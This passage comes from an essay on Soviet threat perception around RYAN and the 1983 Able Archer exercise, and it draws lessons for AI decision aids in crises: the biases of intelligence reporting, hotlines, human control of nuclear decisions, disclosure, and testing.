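| 70 | Desirable safety margin |
| 60 | Safe from an American first strike |
| 45 | Actual rating in 1984 |
| 40 | Critical threshold, below which the KGB would say it could not guarantee Soviet security |

The model was built on the assumption that the United States might attack once it was strong enough, so it inferred intentions from strength. If bad harvests lowered the Soviet rating from 50 to 45, the measured danger of an American attack would rise, although nothing had changed in Washington. Evidence of American restraint could not lower it. This kind of rating also did not account for higher-order beliefs. More Soviet missiles would make the Soviet Union look safer, even if they frightened the Americans into building more of their own.

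The board suggests that such a model appealed to Soviet leaders because almost all of them had trained as engineers. But the board found no link between the model and military plans, and could not tell how much the results influenced the Politburo. Andropov seems to have had a subtler view of his opponent. In a private conversation in 1981 that Miles quotes, he said the Americans wanted enough superiority to declare "checkmate" without starting a war.

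Miles doubts that RYAN could have influenced any major decision in 1983. Documents from East German archives show that it was still a research project, and a month before Able Archer the KGB's head of foreign intelligence told the Stasi that the fundamental decisions had not yet been made. This is hard to reconcile with monthly reports to the Politburo, but the sources may describe different things. The archives mainly cover the shared system for tracking indicators, while the board describes the KGB's own model of relative strength, so the model could have been working even if the shared system was not.

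### Reports that nobody believed

In February 1983 the KGB ordered its stations in NATO countries to report on RYAN every two weeks, even if they had nothing new. According to the board, none of the political officers who worked on RYAN in London believed that an attack was near. The station still sent alarmist reports to satisfy Moscow. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain, called the result a vicious circle, because the reports Moscow demanded alarmed it and led it to demand more.

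Bayes' rule shows how much damage this can do. Suppose Moscow thinks there is a 1 percent chance that an attack is coming. It assumes that a station would send an alarming report 90 percent of the time if an attack were coming and 5 percent of the time if not. One such report raises the probability to about 15 percent, and a second from another station raises it to about 77 percent. But if stations under pressure send alarming reports 80 percent of the time in peacetime, the two reports should raise it only to about 1.3 percent. Moscow would overestimate the risk of attack because it misjudged why its own officers sent the reports.

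An AI decision aid that reads intelligence files would make the same mistake unless it accounted for the incentives of the people who wrote them. A state could have a more sophisticated opponent model than its rival and still predict its opponent less accurately, if the rival's officers feel free to report that nothing is happening and its own do not.

Historians of RYAN face a similar problem, because much of their evidence comes from Gordievsky. When several later accounts repeat his testimony, they count as one source. The Stasi documents support his description of the programme, but not everything he said about its consequences.

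### How near was war during Able Archer?

From 7 to 11 November 1983, NATO held Able Archer, a yearly exercise in the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. That year it used new procedures and simulated a step-by-step rise in alert levels, and some American aircraft taxied out of their hangars carrying dummy warheads. Soviet air units suspended almost all flights, put aircraft on 30 minutes' readiness and moved nuclear weapons to the units that would deliver them. The US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board concluded that Soviet military leaders may have seriously feared that the exercise was cover for a real attack.

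Miles argues that they did not:

- *The timing is wrong.* The Soviet alert ended on 9 November, the day the exercise moved on to simulated nuclear strikes, when fear of a disguised attack should have been greatest. The board dates the suspension of flights to the 10th, still a day before the exercise ended.
- *The leadership took no apparent interest.* When the Politburo met on 15 November, it discussed domestic matters.
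- *The Warsaw Pact knew what it was watching.* East German officers had described the scenario in advance and explained that it did not reflect NATO's real view of the world. A Stasi spy at NATO headquarters saw no preparations for war.

Miles relies partly on interviews with former officials who had reason to deny that they had panicked, and the KGB's archives remain closed. The board relied heavily on American intelligence observations of Soviet forces, which show how ready those forces were but not what Soviet leaders believed. Part of the board's evidence is still secret.

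Other researchers are also divided. In a study for the CIA, Fischer (1997) judged that Soviet fears were probably genuine, but later wrote that the stark tone of Gordievsky's material had mesmerised commentators. Soviet documents published by the National Security Archive (2018) show that worries about war reached the Politburo and General Staff that autumn. But Colom Piella (2024), in *¿Un ataque con misiles nucleares?*, concludes that RYAN probably did not have the central role that many accounts give it. There is good evidence that Soviet leaders feared American intentions in the early 1980s, much weaker evidence that they mistook this exercise for an attack, and still weaker evidence that they were about to strike first.

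US intelligence agencies also had a model of their opponent. In 1984 they stated firmly that Soviet leaders saw no real danger of imminent war and that their warnings were propaganda. The board criticised the agencies for explaining away contrary evidence and for assuming that Soviet leaders thought as Americans did. *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009) describes a 1995 study that also found that American analysts had underestimated Soviet fear of a first strike. Even if Miles is right about Able Archer, the agencies were more certain than their knowledge of the Kremlin justified. They knew that the United States was not planning an attack, but gave too little weight to the possibility that Moscow did not know this.

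### Crisis hotlines

A hotline is meant to let governments clear up a misread action before either side responds to it. One government could explain that a launch was an accident, or ask whether an exercise was only an exercise. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, one such misreading can start a permanent conflict.

The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, after important messages had taken hours to arrive during the Cuban missile crisis. It is hard to prove that a hotline has prevented a war, because governments are most likely to use one when both already want to avoid fighting. A hotline also doesn't help if one side won't answer. China declined a call from the American defence secretary after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, according to the Pentagon.

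An explanation sent over a hotline helps most when the other side can check some of it, because sending a message quickly does not make it credible. A government that explains itself honestly may have to admit an embarrassing failure or reveal how it controls its forces.

### Human control of nuclear decisions

In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. This addresses the danger that software acts on a false alarm before anyone can question it. The statement was political, with no legal force or inspections, and Biden left office two months later. It now depends on whether the US and Chinese governments choose to honour it, and neither can examine the other's command system to check.

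The best-known evidence for human control comes from September 1983, when a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched missiles. The officer on watch, Stanislav Petrov, dismissed the alarm as false, and the General Staff accepted his judgement. During Able Archer, the American intelligence officer Leonard Perroots advised against raising US readiness in response to the Soviet alert. The board called his decision "fortuitous, if ill-informed", because nobody had told him what the alert might mean.

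These cases show that people can stop an escalation, but not that they usually will. Miles sees Petrov's decision as a sign that Soviet officers did not really expect an attack. Officers who did expect one might have believed the satellites. Human control therefore gives less protection if an aid has already convinced the people in charge that war is coming. A leader who orders a strike because of a bad forecast would still comply with the 2024 statement.

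A state that keeps people in control gives up some speed. The board estimated that Soviet leaders would have had ten minutes at most to agree on a response to a surprise attack, and that the strategic arsenal would probably have gone unused without their authorisation. The state also gives up the threat of automatic retaliation. Respondents to Schwartz and Horowitz's public surveys found that threat more believable than one controlled by a leader.

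### Disclosing how an aid is used

Disclosure could reduce the risk that a rival misjudges what an aid can do or who follows its advice. In the CSIS wargame, players who did not know how a rival used AI chose stronger measures to test it. In the earlier bluffing example, war with a strong defender became less likely when the defender knew about the challenger's aid.

Able Archer offers some support for openness, though little of the openness was voluntary. A former member of the Soviet General Staff said the Soviets listened to hourly test signals on NATO's nuclear communications and believed they would recognise a real order to release weapons. Information from spying is often more reassuring than official statements, because the other side did not choose what the spies would find. According to Miles, the White House also sent a deliberate signal by keeping Reagan and other senior figures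 out of the exercise.

The same access would have given Moscow early warning if NATO had really decided to use nuclear weapons. A state that discloses details of its decision aid takes a similar risk, since a rival with a copy can search it for weaknesses, as the attackers of Go programs did. The state could limit this risk by disclosing its rules for using the aid while keeping the model and its data secret. For example, it could announce that it will not raise the alert level of its nuclear forces in response to a forecast until a named official has reviewed the evidence. A rival would learn how the state makes decisions, but not what inputs would mislead the aid. The rival also could not easily check that officials follow the rule.

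Current practice is far from this. When DefenseScoop asked how the transition to a formal programme might affect the use of Maven, the Pentagon declined to comment, citing operational security.

### Testing against unfamiliar opponents

An aid may predict familiar opponents well and fail against a new one, as DORA did in Diplomacy. Developers can look for this weakness by running the aid against simulated rivals with different aims and habits. These should include one that believes it is about to be attacked and one that knows how the aid works. Developers can also test for false alarms. The KGB, for example, could have fed its system data from years in which the United States did not attack and counted how often it gave a warning.

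In August 1984 a senior KGB officer involved in RYAN told Markus Wolf, the Stasi's head of foreign intelligence, that they had to avoid being deceived by its indicators. Schaefer and colleagues report that Wolf asked for constant checks on whether events really amounted to a crisis. Even so, the monthly reports continued until 1989, long after relations had improved.

The board recommended a method that would also suit AI forecasts. Analysts should describe each plausible explanation of a rival's behaviour, estimate its probability, and then estimate the harm from wrongly rejecting it. Suppose officials planning an exercise think there is an 85 percent chance that a rival's talk of war is propaganda or domestic politics, and a 15 percent chance that it reflects real fear. Making the exercise less provocative loses 5 units of training value. Going ahead unchanged loses nothing if the fear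 is not real, but carries an expected loss of 100 units if it is. The expected loss from going ahead is therefore 0.15 × 100 = 15 units, so they should change the exercise, even though they think the fear is probably not real. If an AI aid reported only the most likely explanation, they would leave the exercise unchanged.

Testing takes time, which a government may think it lacks. The order to make Maven a formal programme promised rigorous testing, but a former senior defence official told DefenseScoop that the rushed process had probably left security flaws. The Brennan Center, a policy institute in New York, warned that the Trump administration might weaken American rules on AI risk that were already inadequate. Test results are also sensitive, because a rival could learn how to behave from a list of the opponents that defeat an aid. Developers can test only against opponents they have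 thought of. The KGB, for example, had 292 indicators but had not prepared for an opponent that was growing stronger and had no intention of attacking.
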